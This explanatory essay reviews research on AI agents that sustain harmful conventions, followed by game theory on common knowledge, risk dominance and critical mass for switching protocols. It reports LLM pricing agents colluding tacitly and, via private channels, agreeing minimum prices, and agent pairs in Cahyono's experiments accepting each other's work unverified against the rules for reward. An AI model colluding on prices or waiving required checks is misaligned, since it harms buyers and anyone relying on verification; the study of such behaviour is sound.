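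One clue to the difference is that agents with the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, though such remarks were rare in both groups (221 of 88,419 sentences). To test whether the remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned each run to an early round, erased the agent's notes, and implanted a plan such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". Over 3,024 trials, the next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run (the monopoly mark-up over cost was about 0.92). Erasing the notes and implanting a plan to undercut instead lowered prices by 0.038, so the erasure alone can't explain both changes. The written plan does influence the price, though only slightly from one round to the next.

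Some runs paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second, which is fairly close to a unilateral change of prompt. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the more aggressive prompt charged less than its rival and earned more, and the rival charged less than it would have against an agent using the same prompt as itself. So an operator who changes only its own agent's prompt can move the other seller's price, at least when both agents start with no history. These runs don't show what happens when one seller changes its prompt after prices have settled at a high level.

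### Later models

Models newer than GPT-4 also show the tendency, although its strength varies a good deal. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first-prompt runs with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72. Profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive price.

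In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared the cheapest models of four providers in a market with four sellers. When all four used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Mixing the models did not in itself reduce collusion.

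Agents can also agree on prices outright if they can communicate privately. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents without any direct channel used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion, but it doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the competitive level, and sellers with equal costs may also match prices when they compete.

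Anthropic connects the result to how similarly copies of a model act. In an unrelated test, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If copies behave this similarly, a fresh copy may reproduce a price without learning it from other agents, and in that case an operator who installs one changes very little.

### Whether a rival answers a price cut

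An operator whose new agent undercuts the others needs to know how they will respond. Fish and colleagues inferred retaliation from a statistical link between each agent's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that such a link also arises between sellers who only maximise current profit, because each seller's best price depends on the other's. When they told an agent to consider only the current round, it produced the same pattern.

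Tran and Yu therefore tested enforcement directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the undisturbed market. A rival pursuing only current profit would cut its own price by roughly 30 to 40% as much. They call the response enforcement if it is larger than this and makes the original cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it.

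Most of their work concerns small language models that they trained further by reinforcement learning. Two training partners produced agents that looked the same from outside:

- Against a rival that copied the agent's last price, the agent learned to keep its price high. Two copies of it, paired together, both charged twice their cost. Neither responded when the other cut its price by 10 per cent, so undercutting paid.
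- Against a rival that kept undercutting, the agent learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this agent also charged twice their cost, but each followed a 10 per cent cut in full. In four of nine training runs, that response made the cut unprofitable.

Both kinds of pair earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. An operator who replaced one agent with a persistent undercutter would gain at its rival's expense in the first kind, and could lose in the second. The operator couldn't predict the outcome from prices, because both kinds of pair charged the same. Enforcement in the second kind was weak, since price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them. None of the language models learned by itself to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, mostly because they hardly ever tried one.

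Without such training, only one of nine pricing agents, GPT-5.2 running under the procedure of Fish and colleagues, punished a price cut. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. The sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and in two of them prices were still falling at round 100, so the results may not conflict with theirs. Other models also wrote about price wars and retaliation in their notes, but didn't retaliate when Tran and Yu cut the price.

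For most of the prompted agents tested so far, fear of retaliation is a poor explanation of high prices. The prices more likely come from the model's own rules of thumb, and a rival could profitably undercut such an agent.

### Replacing an agent after the habit has formed

None of these experiments replaced an agent halfway through. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical agents settled at prices near $1.79. According to Cahyono (2026), that paper named replacing an agent midway as an unexplored question. Cahyono studies the question outside markets in a preprint, *Sticky Collusion*.

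Cahyono used a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents, Alice and Bob, check each other's work over a series of episodes. In each episode:

1. each agent tests a different piece of code and records whether it has a bug;
2. the two exchange evidence in two rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters per message;
3. each accepts or rejects the other's work;
4. each learns whether it has earned a reward, and writes a private reflection.

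The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, which is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. The log never fits in the messages, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict is correct about whether the work was sound, and the work usually is sound, so accepting based on a short summary usually earns those points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. Anyone relying on the agents to carry out the full check would be harmed.

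Cahyono tested three models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, he saved the records of 15 pairs when both agents had accepted for the second time. He then restarted these 45 histories under different conditions, for 1,325 runs in all. Because every condition started from the same histories, differences between conditions can't come from how the habit formed. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the restart, usually over four or five episodes.

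| Change at the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops; agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops; agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops; one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
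| Reward stops; both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that were never rewarded did not acquire the habit, so the reward was needed to start it. Once the habit had formed, the agents largely kept it up without the reward.

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so the joint rate in the table fell to zero. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. The rates for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were lower than with the old partner (88 and 100 per cent), so a partner that followed the rules had some influence. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new made no difference.

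When the reward continued after one agent was replaced, the joint habit usually came back. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted together twice in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. With Gemini, the counts were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. With DeepSeek, they were 15 of 15 in both cases, because its agents formed the habit so readily that an experienced partner couldn't speed it up.

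The joint habit returned sooner largely because one of the two agents was already accepting, so only the newcomer still had to learn to accept through the reward. Newcomers probably didn't learn this mainly from their partners. Every newcomer began by rejecting, and Gemini was the only model whose newcomers clearly accepted more often beside an experienced agent than its fresh agents did beside each other.

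The habit often returned even when the newcomer was a different company's model. This happened in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when the same models were paired but both agents were fresh. The newcomer's model mattered. All 15 Gemini agents returned to the habit with a DeepSeek newcomer, but only 6 of 15 GPT-6-Luna agents did so with a Gemini newcomer.

### Where the habit was stored

Wiping both memories ended the habit in every history, but deleting one part of the record often left it intact. Without the old messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped accepting altogether, Gemini pairs accepted jointly in 45 per cent of episodes, and DeepSeek pairs still did so in every episode. Deleting the reasons the agents had given for past verdicts reduced joint acceptance to 26 per cent with GPT-6-Luna and made almost no difference to the other two. Deleting the private reflections had little effect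 on any of the three.

In a small follow-up, five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. Their habit faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory and was gone by the fifth episode, while pairs with a full record kept it for all ten episodes. At least for this model, unrewarded repetition wasn't enough to sustain the habit.

Cahyono also removed the cause by telling the agents that the character limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs, and he planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases across the three models, and agents with wiped memories never did. Once the experienced agents could follow the rule without giving up the reward, they did so immediately. So they had learned something more like a belief that a summary would do when the full log wasn't available than a habit of repeating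 themselves.

These results come from one game and mostly from one kind of task. In a small repeat with database searches instead of code, GPT-6-Luna's habit persisted when the reward stopped without notice, but almost vanished when the agents were told the reward had stopped. Cahyono included only pairs that had formed the habit within ten episodes, and slower pairs might give it up more easily. Every agent also kept a full transcript, whereas many deployed agents may store summaries or retrieve selected passages.

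The payoffs also differ from those of a locked-in convention. An agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict whatever its partner decided, so each agent had its own reason to accept. An operator choosing a protocol, by contrast, gains by adopting it only if enough others do. So although the game shows how firmly an agent can keep to a habit, it doesn't show whether an operator who departs from a convention alone will lose by it.

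Two attempts to run the same test in markets were inconclusive. In the first, GPT-6-Luna agents played the pricing game of Fish and colleagues, and three of five pairs settled in the price band Cahyono counted as collusive. Replacing one agent usually moved the pair's prices out of that band, but only because new agents opened near the highest price the prompt allowed, above the monopoly level. In the second, a simulated auction, sellers whose memories had been wiped read the public record of trades and continued at the last price. No seller could gain by undercutting, so the price would not have fallen anyway.

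### Incentive, partner, memory and task

The same incentive that started the habit also led newcomers to adopt it. Replacing an agent in a real market leaves that incentive in place, because the newcomer earns its profits under the same conditions as its predecessor. The newcomer is therefore likely to drift towards the old pattern unless the operator also changes what it rewards or instructs the agent to do. Removing the incentive for all agents would prevent this drift, but it would not by itself end the habit in agents that already have it.

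Changing the partner affected Cahyono's language-model agents less than it affected Q-learning agents. The remaining agents kept their habit with a new partner, so an operator can't count on one well-behaved agent to reform the others. The operator can make sure that its own agent refuses, which is enough when the harmful act needs both sides, such as when two agents must agree to waive a check. In a market, though, refusing may mean losing the deal, and the operator bears that loss alone.

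Memory is the easiest part of an agent for its operator to change, but rivals' agents keep their own memories, and a new agent can read a public price history on its first day. Wiping only part of the memory is also unreliable, because the part that sustains the habit differs from model to model. Where the habit comes from the model's general tendencies, as the high opening prices of fresh agents suggest, wiping the memory doesn't remove it, and the operator has to change the prompt or the model.

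In Cahyono's game, repairing the task by lifting the character limit worked immediately for every model, even though the agents kept their memories. But neither agent could have lifted the limit itself. Similarly, if a protocol has no room for a security certificate that its own rules require, every replacement agent will face the same choice between breaking the rule and doing no business, so whoever maintains the protocol has to fix it.

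## Common knowledge and switching together

Suppose the maintainer of an insecure protocol publishes a better one. Every operator tests it, finds that it works and would like the whole market to switch. The market may still not switch, because an operator benefits from switching only if enough others do too, and its own good opinion of the new protocol is a poor guide to what they will do.

### What the operators know about each other

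Suppose ten operators run agents on protocol A, and the maintainer emails each of them that protocol B is ready. If the emails are separate and mention no other recipients, each operator has only private knowledge. It knows that B is ready but not whether anyone else knows.

In this example all ten operators know that B is ready, which game theorists call mutual knowledge. Mutual knowledge requires only that everybody knows the fact, so a group can have it without anyone realising. The maintainer could send a second email saying that all ten have read the first. Everyone would then know that everyone knows, but an operator might still wonder whether the others had opened the second email. If the maintainer instead announced it on a video call, with all ten operators watching one another listen, that doubt would not arise at any level, and B's readiness would be common knowledge.

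The news about B is the same in every case, and the operators differ only in how confident they can be that the others will act on it.

### How sure an operator has to be

Suppose two operators both use protocol A. If both stay on A, each earns 4, and if both move to protocol B, each earns 6. If they end up on different protocols, they can't deal with each other and earn nothing. An operator who thinks the other will move with probability p expects to earn 6p from moving and 4(1 − p) from staying, so moving is at least as good as staying if p is at least 0.4.

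Suppose A is worth 3 even to an operator whose partner has left, perhaps because some outside customers still use it. The expected value of staying is then 4(1 − p) + 3p, or 4 − p. Moving is at least as good only if 6p ≥ 4 − p, so p must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Both operators still prefer a joint move, but an operator who thinks the other is equally likely to move or stay would move in the first version and stay in this one.

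John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of risk dominance captures this difference. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives an equivalent test. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the amounts each player would lose by switching away alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the first version, the products are 4 × 4 = 16 for A and 6 × 6 = 36 for B. In the second, a player who switches away from B alone loses only 3, so the product for B falls to 9 and A becomes risk-dominant.

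Harsanyi and Selten held that an equilibrium better for everyone should take priority over a safer one, though van Damme and Carlsson note that the two knew how questionable the justification was. Van Damme and Carlsson's example is a bet that wins you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. You both gain if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will. They believe many people would hesitate to accept even if the two players could talk first.

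### When everybody has to move

With more operators, how confident each must be that the others will switch depends on how many must use B for it to work. Suppose B is worth 6 to each operator if all of them use it and nothing otherwise, perhaps because a single agent on A exposes everyone's messages. An operator who stays on A gets 4 whatever the others do. Switching is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others switch is at least two-thirds.

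If each of the others moves independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each operator:

| Operators in total | Chance that all the others move | Expected payoff from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 5.70 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 3.78 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

Two operators would both move, but ten would narrowly stay. A hundred would move only if each were about 99.6 per cent reliable.

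The calculation assumes that the agents decide independently. If all hundred ran on one supplier's model and would either all move or all stay, the chance of a complete move would be 0.95, however many operators there were. The calculation also assumes that the switch works only if every agent moves. In the hundred-agent market described earlier, a user of B earns in proportion to the share of agents on B, so an expected share of 95 per cent would be far more than enough to make switching worthwhile.

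### The electronic mail game

Operators could try to remove their doubts by confirming with each other, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that this can fail even after a very long exchange. The game is closely related to an older puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by unreliable messengers.

The game can be restated as a choice of protocol, with the probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Two firms, Kestrel and Heron, have the second set of payoffs above, so each needs to be 57 per cent sure that the other will choose B before choosing it too. With probability 0.51, B has a fault that makes it worthless, and only Kestrel can test it. If B works, Kestrel's computer automatically notifies Heron's, which acknowledges the notice. The two computers keep acknowledging each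 other's messages until one goes missing, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Both firms then choose a protocol.

1. If Kestrel finds a fault, it sends nothing and stays on A.
2. If Heron receives nothing, either B is faulty (probability 0.51) or B works and the notice went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). A fault is about 99 per cent likely, so Heron stays on A.
3. If Kestrel sends the notice and gets no acknowledgement, either the notice went missing (0.01) or the acknowledgement did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3 per cent, and in that case Heron stays on A, as step 2 showed. The chance that Heron moves is therefore at most 49.7 per cent, so Kestrel stays on A.
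4. If Heron acknowledges the notice and hears nothing more, there is again a 50.3 per cent chance that its own message went missing. Kestrel would then be in the position described in step 3 and would stay on A, so Heron stays too.

The same reasoning applies after every further message. If B works, the computers send a hundred messages on average before one goes missing. Both firms then know that B works, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet both stay on A.

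Whether the operators switch depends on the payoffs. In the first version of the game, an operator needs only 40 per cent confidence to switch, so 49.7 per cent is enough. There is then an equilibrium in which Kestrel switches as soon as it has sent the notice and Heron switches as soon as it has received it. In the second version, switching fails because messages are unreliable and the old convention is also the safer choice.

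The firms can still fail to coordinate when the details change. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) found that the failure persists when messages have more realistic timing. It also persists when more than two players meet publicly but never all together, much as in a standards body that works through separate committees.

### Common p-belief

Operators rarely achieve strict common knowledge, since there is always some chance that somebody's connection dropped during the call. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a weaker condition that can be enough. It starts from a chosen level of confidence, p, such as 90 per cent. A fact is common p-belief if all the participants are at least that confident of it, all are at least that confident that the others are too, and so on without end. As p rises to 1, the condition approaches common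 knowledge.

Morris and Shin (2000), in their survey of the field, *Global Games*, explain a shortcut proved by Monderer and Samet that avoids working through the endless list of beliefs about beliefs. An event is "p-evident" if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

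If moving to B is the best choice for anyone at least 57 per cent sure that the others will move, there is an equilibrium in which everyone moves whenever the payoffs are common 0.57-belief.

The firms in the electronic mail game never reach that point. Whichever event we start from, such as the arrival of the first notice or the tenth acknowledgement, one firm will sometimes be unsure whether it happened and give it a probability of only 49.7 per cent. So however many messages arrive, the fact that B works is common p-belief only for p up to just below one-half.

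Telling both firms in the same way avoids the problem. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who does this, and finds that the players can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator emails both firms when B works, each email goes missing 1 per cent of the time, and neither firm acknowledges receipt. A firm that receives the email is 99 per cent sure that the other has received it too. The event that both received it is therefore 0.99-evident. Both can then move, although neither knows for certain that the other knows.

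Dropping the acknowledgements would help Kestrel and Heron even without a mediator. If Kestrel sent one notice and Heron's computer were set up not to reply, Kestrel would be 99 per cent sure that Heron had received it, which is more than enough. Under the original rules, Kestrel expects a reply, so its confidence falls sharply when none arrives.

### Slight doubt about the payoffs

In the electronic mail game, operators doubt whether a message arrived. They may also differ slightly in their estimates of how good the new protocol is. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies two-player, two-action games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

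In an example from Morris and Shin, put here in protocol terms, an operator that stays on A gets a payoff of 0. One that moves to B gets θ if the other operator moves too and θ − 1 if it doesn't. If both operators knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, it would be an equilibrium for both to move, and also for both to stay. Instead, each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ and no reason to think that estimate is higher or lower than the other's.

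An operator whose estimate is below 0 stays on A, because moving would lose money even if the other operator moved too. If an operator's estimate is exactly 0, there is an even chance that the other's is below 0 and that the other therefore stays. Moving then pays at most 0 − ½ on average, so this operator also stays, as does one whose estimate is slightly above 0. The other operator can reason the same way, which rules out moving at somewhat higher estimates. Repeating this reasoning rules out moving at any estimate below ½.

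The argument also works downwards from high estimates. An operator with an estimate above 1 moves whatever the other does. At an estimate of exactly 1, there is at least an even chance that the other operator moves too, so moving gains at least ½ on average. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates, down to ½. Each operator therefore moves if its estimate is above ½ and stays if it is below, however small the errors are. At a true value of 0.4, both operators would stay, even though both could be almost certain that they would gain by moving together.

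Morris and Shin show that, with many operators, a simple rule gives the same answer in a wide class of such games. Each operator assumes that the share of others who move is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and picks the action with the higher average payoff. In the hundred-agent market, A yields 4(1 − x) and B yields 6x when a share x has moved to B. The averages are 2 and 3, so the operator picks B. If A still yields 3 to an agent left alone on it, A's average rises to 3.5 and the operator picks A.

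A switch is much less likely if it works only when everybody moves. Van Damme and Carlsson calculate that n players will then take the risky option only if the safe one is worth less than 1/n of what full cooperation would bring. For ten operators, A would have to be worth less than a tenth of B. Other theories of how players choose between equilibria give limits of 0.5, about 0.18 and about 0.002 for ten operators, although all of them give one-half for two players. If A is worth two-thirds of B, all these theories predict that the operators will stay on A.

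These results concern a single simultaneous choice by players with no history. Operators who have used A for years have also watched each other use it, which gives them a further reason to expect more of the same. (Theories of stochastic stability instead ask which convention survives occasional mistakes over a long period.)

### Objections to these results

Two firms seem unlikely to stay on a bad protocol after fifty confirmations. *Relaxing Common Belief* (2021) calls the agents' behaviour in Rubinstein's game unexpected and unrealistic. People probably stop reasoning after a few steps, decide that two confirmations are plenty, and switch. If each expects the other to do this, the chain of argument never starts. We can't assume that AI agents would behave as people do or as the theory predicts. A hand-written program could follow the full argument, while a language model might well imitate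 people who confirm a meeting once and then turn up.

Global games are less vulnerable to this objection. Morris and Shin emphasise that players can arrive at the predicted action through the simple rule above, without thinking about anybody's beliefs about beliefs. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for the predictions as strong, citing Heinemann and others (2009) and Elbittar and others (2014). Van Damme and Carlsson point to older experiments in which people often failed to coordinate on the equilibrium that was best for everyone.

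A more serious objection is that the predictions depend on the kind of uncertainty assumed. In the global game, the operators are all estimating the same quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider players who each have a small, independent chance ε of being privately tempted to take the safe option. An operator might, for example, have frozen its software budget for reasons unrelated to B. The cooperative equilibrium then survives if (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least the value of the safe option divided by the value of full cooperation. With ten operators and A worth two-thirds of B, all ten can move to B if ε is below about 4.4 per cent. Under the global game, they would stay on A. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right assumption depends on the context.

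Accurate public information can also bring back multiple equilibria. In Morris and Shin's example, the prediction of a single outcome depends on operators relying mostly on private estimates. There is one equilibrium if private estimates are typically off by 0.1 and the public estimate by 0.5, but there can be several if the public estimate is as accurate as the private ones. An accurate public announcement therefore makes a joint move possible where private doubt had ruled it out, but doesn't guarantee one, since staying on A may also be an equilibrium.

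### Public events

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe uses common knowledge to explain why societies spend so much on ceremonies. He starts from the kind of problem the operators face, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. A public ceremony lets everyone present see that everyone else has received the same message. According to *From weddings to football the value of communal activities*, an article on the book, the content of a presidential inauguration matters less than the viewers' knowledge that everyone is seeing the same event. People who know that others recognise the new president have more reason to do so themselves.

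On this account, the content of a message is separate from how public it is. A million people could each receive the full text of an inauguration speech in a private letter, and none of them would know from the letter that the others had read it.

Chwe tested the idea on advertising during American football's Super Bowl, in a 1998 study that Morris and Shin summarise. Advertisers pay more per viewer there than they do for smaller audiences. If the extra money buys common knowledge, it should matter most for products that people prefer to share with others, such as beer or a computer that is more useful when others own one, and little for batteries. Chwe found that the advertisers paying the premium were the ones selling products people prefer to share. The test is indirect because it relies on Chwe's own judgement about which products involve coordination.

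Morris and Shin give a similar explanation for why financial markets react to central-bank announcements that contain little news. Traders care about how other traders will respond, so a public statement affects them more than equally accurate private information would. They also note that a briefing by conference call moves markets more than separate briefings with the same content. By the same logic, a protocol's maintainer would do better to announce B to all operators at once than to persuade them one by one.

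### What could do this for software agents

Instead of a ceremony, operators of AI agents could use a public page that lists the current protocol version and that every agent checks before dealing with others. Like a mediator, the page would inform everyone in the same way. Its value depends on how many others each operator expects to check it and act on it, so publishing the list of agents that check it would also help.

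An agent that reads an announcement may not change its behaviour. In Cahyono's experiments, DeepSeek agents kept accepting unverified work in every episode after learning that the reward for it had stopped. Operators may therefore want to know that other operators have changed their agents' code or instructions, not just that those agents have read the announcement.

A version statement could provide part of this assurance. An agent would state that it can use B, and a potential partner could check by sending it a test message in B's format. A successful test shows that the agent can use B, though its operator may still have set it to prefer A.

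How credible an untested statement is depends on the speaker's incentives. Morris and Shin discuss a version of their example in which the players announce their estimates before choosing. If neither gains when the other moves alone, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and reach the best joint outcome. If each gains whenever the other moves, regardless of its own choice, each wants to persuade the other to move, and they won't both be fully honest. In both two-operator games above, an operator on A loses when the other leaves, so its statements are fairly credible. A competitor's statements would be less credible if it hoped to win customers while its rivals' agents were busy switching.

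Conditional commitments would go further. Each of a hundred operators could sign a commitment, enforced by its agent's code, to move to B once all hundred have signed. With the payoffs used above for a protocol that needs everybody, a signer earns 6 if the rest sign and 4 if they don't, so signing carries no risk even for an operator with little faith in the others. Moving without such a commitment required each of the others to be 99.6 per cent reliable.

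All the operators must still learn that the last signature has arrived. If a register sent each agent a separate notice and 1 per cent of the notices went missing, the chance that all ninety-nine others had received theirs would be only 0.37. Agents that keep checking a shared register until they get an answer would largely avoid this problem, especially if the commitments also set a date for the switch. Public pledges among people can be conditional in a similar way.

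### Why common knowledge does not end collusion

All of these methods help participants do together what each already wants to do. Sellers who profit from a high price would have no reason to lower it, even if it were common knowledge among them that they could all switch tomorrow and that buyers would benefit.

Common knowledge may even make collusion easier to start. Suppose each seller in the earlier price game either starts high, backed by the threat of permanent low prices, or simply prices low from the beginning. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present values are:

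| | Rival starts high | Rival always low |
|---|---|---|
| Start high | 100 | 56 |
| Always low | 69 | 60 |

Starting with a high price is worthwhile for a seller who thinks the rival has at least a 4 in 35 chance (about 11 per cent) of doing the same. Collusion is the risk-dominant choice, and sellers need very little reassurance to attempt it.

At a discount factor of 0.6, the high price can still last once both sellers charge it, but starting high is profitable only for a seller who is at least 80 per cent sure the other will too. Two sellers who don't know each other's plans may well price low. If both announced their pricing rules on a public page, or let each other inspect their agents' code, they could become that confident without meeting. The same register that helps operators leave a bad protocol could therefore help sellers raise prices, and buyers are better off if the sellers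 remain unsure of each other.

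## How many agents must change before the rest follow

A new convention's critical mass is the share of participants who must adopt it before the rest follow. In the hundred-agent protocol market, if a share x of agents is on B, an agent on B earns 6x and an agent on A earns 4(1 − x). These payoffs are equal when x is 0.4, so the critical mass is 40 per cent. Once forty agents are on B, each remaining operator gains by moving. With fewer than forty, the operators who moved early do better by going back.

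That figure assumes that every agent deals equally with all the others and that its operator knows x. Most agents have a limited set of partners and learn about the rest of the market only from their own dealings. Both facts can greatly change the figure.

### Partners and memory

Suppose the hundred agents stand in a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours, so x is now the share of an agent's own partners on B. An agent with one neighbour on B earns 3 by using B and 2 by using A, so it switches to B. Two adjacent agents on B are therefore enough to convert everyone, which lowers the critical mass from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. The two keep each other on B, the agents on either side of them switch, and B spreads around the ring.

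This works only with suitable payoffs. In the version of the game where A still pays 3 to an agent whose partner has switched to B, the threshold is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. An agent with one neighbour on A and one on B then earns 3.5 on A and 3 on B, so the two pioneers return to A. Dealing with only a few neighbours helps a new convention spread from a small cluster if an agent whose partners are evenly split would choose it. Otherwise, having few neighbours protects the old convention.

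An agent that judges by only a few recent dealings is more easily misled by chance. Suppose 10 per cent of a large population always use B, partners meet at random, and an ordinary agent switches to B when more than 40 per cent of its remembered partners used it. An agent that remembers two dealings will reach that threshold 19 per cent of the time, while one that remembers twelve will reach it 0.4 per cent of the time. With longer memories, the committed agents therefore make far fewer converts who could help spread B.

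Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found the same effect in simulations of simple agents that copied the behaviour they had seen most often among their neighbours. Longer memories raised the critical mass, though each extra step of memory added less than the one before. Committed agents who stayed in one place had to make up roughly 25 per cent of the population. If they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour, about a tenth of that number was enough. For a software agent, the equivalent of moving would be taking on new partners.

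### Change by accident

Agents can also leave a convention by accident, through a fault or a misread message, and enough accidents at once could push a population past its critical mass. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, worked out which convention prevails in the long run if participants usually make their best choice but occasionally make mistakes.

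Nine agents play the original protocol game. In each round, every agent chooses the protocol that would have given the higher payoff, given the share of agents using each one in the last round, but has a 1 per cent chance of using the other by mistake.

1. If all nine use A and three slip, a third of them are on B. That is below 40 per cent, so everyone is back on A in the next round. If four slip, the share is 44 per cent and everyone moves to B.
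2. If all nine use B and five slip, four are still on B, which is 44 per cent, so everyone returns to B. Only six slips bring the share down to a third and send everyone to A.

The chance that at least four of the nine slip in the same round is about 1.2 in a million, and the chance that at least six do is about 8 in 100 billion. The population therefore stays on A for about 830,000 rounds on average and on B for about 12 billion, so over a very long period it spends nearly all its time on B. Economists call B stochastically stable, meaning that the population would still spend much of its time there however rare slips became.

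In two-option games like this one, the stochastically stable convention is generally the risk-dominant one. If an agent left alone on A still gets a payoff of 3, the counts swap, so leaving A takes six slips and leaving B takes four. The population then spends most of its time on A, although every agent would get a higher payoff if all were on B.

Even when the long run favours B, the switch from A can take too long to help an operator. At one round an hour, 830,000 rounds take more than 90 years. With 99 agents, forty must slip at the same time, and the average wait is about 2 × 10⁵² rounds.

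Glenn Ellison showed, also in 1993, that local interaction can greatly shorten the wait for a convention to change. If the 99 agents are arranged in a ring and deal only with their neighbours, two adjacent slips to B are enough to start it spreading. That happens about once in a hundred rounds, and B then takes about fifty more rounds to reach everyone.

These waiting times assume that agents slip independently and equally often under both conventions, which may not be true of agents that share a model. If a supplier's update had a 1 per cent chance in each round of switching all 99 agents at once, the average wait would be 100 rounds, and the population would be as likely to lose a good convention this way as a bad one.

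### Experiments with people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured a critical mass in groups of people. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs. Each pair saw a picture of a face, and both partners typed a name for it. The partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they differed. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always gave a different name.

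In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members. All of these groups kept the old name, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary members were using the new one at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most ordinary members switched. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and in one case a single extra confederate separated success from failure.

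Participants earned the same for agreeing on either name, so someone who knew what everyone was using would have switched only when more than half the group had. A quarter was enough, on the researchers' model, because participants went by what they had recently seen, which Centola and colleagues estimated at roughly their last 9 to 13 rounds. If members remember twelve rounds and a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, an ordinary member will at first have seen it in more than half of those rounds about 1.4 per cent of the time. Members who have seen it that often switch, so everyone else sees the new name more often. The model's threshold for large groups is 24.3 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value, and they tested only ten groups playing one game.

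Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a situation closer to a harmful convention. Participants' preferences gradually turned against the norm their group was following, so each had to weigh the benefit of leaving it against the disadvantage of acting differently from the others. The researchers compared the outcomes with a threshold model, in which a person's willingness to leave depends on how many others have already left.

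In a simple model, the share of agents that must change before the rest follow depends on the benefit of the new behaviour and the penalty for a mismatch. Suppose the new behaviour is worth b more to each agent, and an agent loses c when its partner behaves differently. If a share x has already changed, another agent gains by changing when b − c(1 − x) is more than −cx, which means that x must exceed ½ − b/(2c). With b = 2, the threshold is 25 per cent if c is 4 and 45 per cent if c is 20.

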